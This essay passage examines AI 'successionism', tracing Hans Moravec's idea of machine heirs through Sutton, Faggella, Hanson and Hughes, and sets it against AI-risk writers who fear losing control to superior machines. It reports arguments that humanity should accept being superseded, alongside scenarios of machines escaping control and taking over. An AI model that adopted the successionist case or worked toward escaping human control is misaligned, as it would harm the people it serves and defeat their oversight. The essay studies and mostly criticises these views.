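Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training a program through rewards), has made the best-known recent case for AI succeeding humanity. In a talk recorded for a 2023 conference in Shanghai, he argued that this succession was inevitable and that people should prepare for it without fear. He quoted Moravec's lines about giving the machines every advantage and bowing out. Because he used them to make the same argument, the quotation is firm evidence of Moravec's influence.

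In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession is inevitable for four reasons. Humanity has no single government that could decide what happens, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. The first reason matches Moravec's picture of a world of competing powers, and the next two look much more plausible than they did in 1988. The last is less certain, because clever people often work for richer or better-armed ones, though a very large gap in intelligence might change that.

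None of these reasons implies that the result would be good. Sutton said that people can choose to regard the machines as offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. Moravec had presented the family relationship as a fact about where robots come from. Sutton's version is more candid, but choosing to call a machine our child does not affect how it will treat us.

Other successionists set conditions. Daniel Faggella, an AI market analyst who has organized meetings on the subject, uses the term "worthy successor" for a posthuman mind so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it decide the future of life. He thinks such a mind would have to be conscious and keep creating new kinds of value, so an unconscious machine that won the competition would not qualify. The term matches Moravec's 1993 phrase, but the words are so ordinary that Faggella may not have taken it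 from him. Faggella's conditions are an improvement, but nobody yet knows how to test a machine for consciousness.

It is hard to tell how many people in the industry hold such views. Elon Musk has said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for siding with people against future machines. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025), a philosopher who opposes replacing humanity, gives the investor Peter Thiel as an example. When a New York Times columnist asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, he hesitated for a long time before saying yes. He then said that he wanted technology to transform people's bodies and minds, which Torres compares with eugenics. But Thiel wanted people to live to enjoy these changes, so the exchange is weak evidence that he would welcome their replacement.

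Laura Spinney reported a similar mixture of ideas in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (The Guardian, 2026), an article prompted by renewed interest in Moravec's book. It opens with a Silicon Valley dinner party where, according to one guest, the host told a group of AI workers that they belonged to the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because they could upload their minds instead. Moravec treated uploading and machine offspring as separate ideas. Huxiu reports that he no longer wants to upload himself, since it sounds uncomfortable and rather painful.

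Critics also cite Moravec. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in *The New Atlantis*, opens with his prediction of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and treats such forecasts as a project to make people extinct. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) names Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who made similar forecasts, as early sources of the dream that technology will free minds from their bodies.

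Opposition also comes from people who want to change human nature. James Hughes, the bioethicist who had praised Moravec's pension in his debate with Hanson, spent fifteen years disagreeing with Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who opposed radical enhancement. Agar argued that our values depend on what kind of creature we are, and that greatly enhanced people would become a separate ruling class. Even if that class were kind, he argued, everyone else would live under a power they could not understand. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) still rejects this argument when it is applied to people who improve themselves gradually and democratically, but he now thinks it is a strong argument against alien machine minds and the "AI successionists" who welcome them.

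Hughes's distinction is hard to reconcile with Moravec's expectation that ex-humans and machines would become indistinguishable. But the distinction depends on the speed and kind of change. Someone who bought enough mental parts from AIs could end up as strange as a mind with no human ancestor.

### Hanson's strange descendants

Hanson is friendlier to such minds than most of Moravec's critics. In Spinney's article, he applies the phrase "mind children" to future minds.

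In essays on AI since 2023, Hanson has argued that much of the fear of AI is fear of the future. Foragers would have disliked many of farmers' habits, and farmers would dislike many of ours, but few of us think our ancestors should have had the power to prevent us. He expects values to keep changing whether our descendants are biological or artificial. He also suspects that people who fear AI often treat it as a rival tribe when they could count it as family.

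Moravec went further because he thought the machines would be better than us. According to Huxiu, he said around 1999 that the noblest role he could imagine for humanity was to produce artificial descendants who surpass us as far as possible. He asked Platt whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera". Hanson doesn't promise that ems, who work long hours for low pay, will be better than us. He asks people to tolerate descendants whose values they would not have chosen, but not to step aside for them. He relies on shared laws and property to keep the peace while humans and ems coexist.

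The comparison with past generations supports sympathy for ems, which begin as copies of people, more than for the AI systems that exist now. Farmers had the same kind of brain as foragers and raised the same kind of children, so affection, pain and play survived every change of custom, but a machine designed from scratch might have none of these.

### Why most work on AI risk rejected the consolation

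People forecast superior machines and worried about controlling them before *Mind Children*. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave people far behind. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) revisits Good's paper, which people usually cite for that passage. Much as Moravec did, Good thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. But he added the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control, whereas Moravec wanted docile machines only for a limited retirement period.

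Later writers on AI risk kept Good's concern. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, an extract from his book *The Precipice* published in Nautilus, begins with a 2016 survey in which leading AI researchers gave, on average, a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. Ord argues that the most plausible threat to humanity's existence from AI would come from success in building such machines, because people might lose control of their own fate. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* warns of a future that "has little to do with anything humans value".

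This objection does not require special attachment to the human body. Gwern's list includes the question of whether AI safety researchers are "defending value, defending primates, or confusing the two". Bostrom, at least, is defending value, since he would accept conscious minds made of silicon. Someone with this view could welcome artificial heirs if they had good reason to think the heirs would have lives worth living and care about something besides growth. Moravec assumed that the heirs' origin was a good enough reason to think so.

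Many people who build AI now accept Moravec's forecast but share the fear he dismissed. Gilman (2026) reports in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10 per cent. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, said companies keep building because of competitive pressure. Moravec's forecast relies on the same pressure, but he welcomed the outcome.

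Hubinger's figure also affects Moravec's argument that some natural disaster will eventually destroy a humanity that stands still. Ord puts the total risk of extinction from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If people waited a century and used the time to reduce the danger from AI by one percentage point, they would gain a hundred times as much safety as they lost. Hubinger's estimate is a guess, and one critic Gilman quotes thinks Hubinger made it up, but waiting would still be safer if the true danger were 2 per cent and delay could halve it.

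The case for haste is stronger when it includes nuclear war and engineered diseases, which Ord considers far more likely than an asteroid impact. Machines might help prevent those disasters, but only if their goals gave them reason to.
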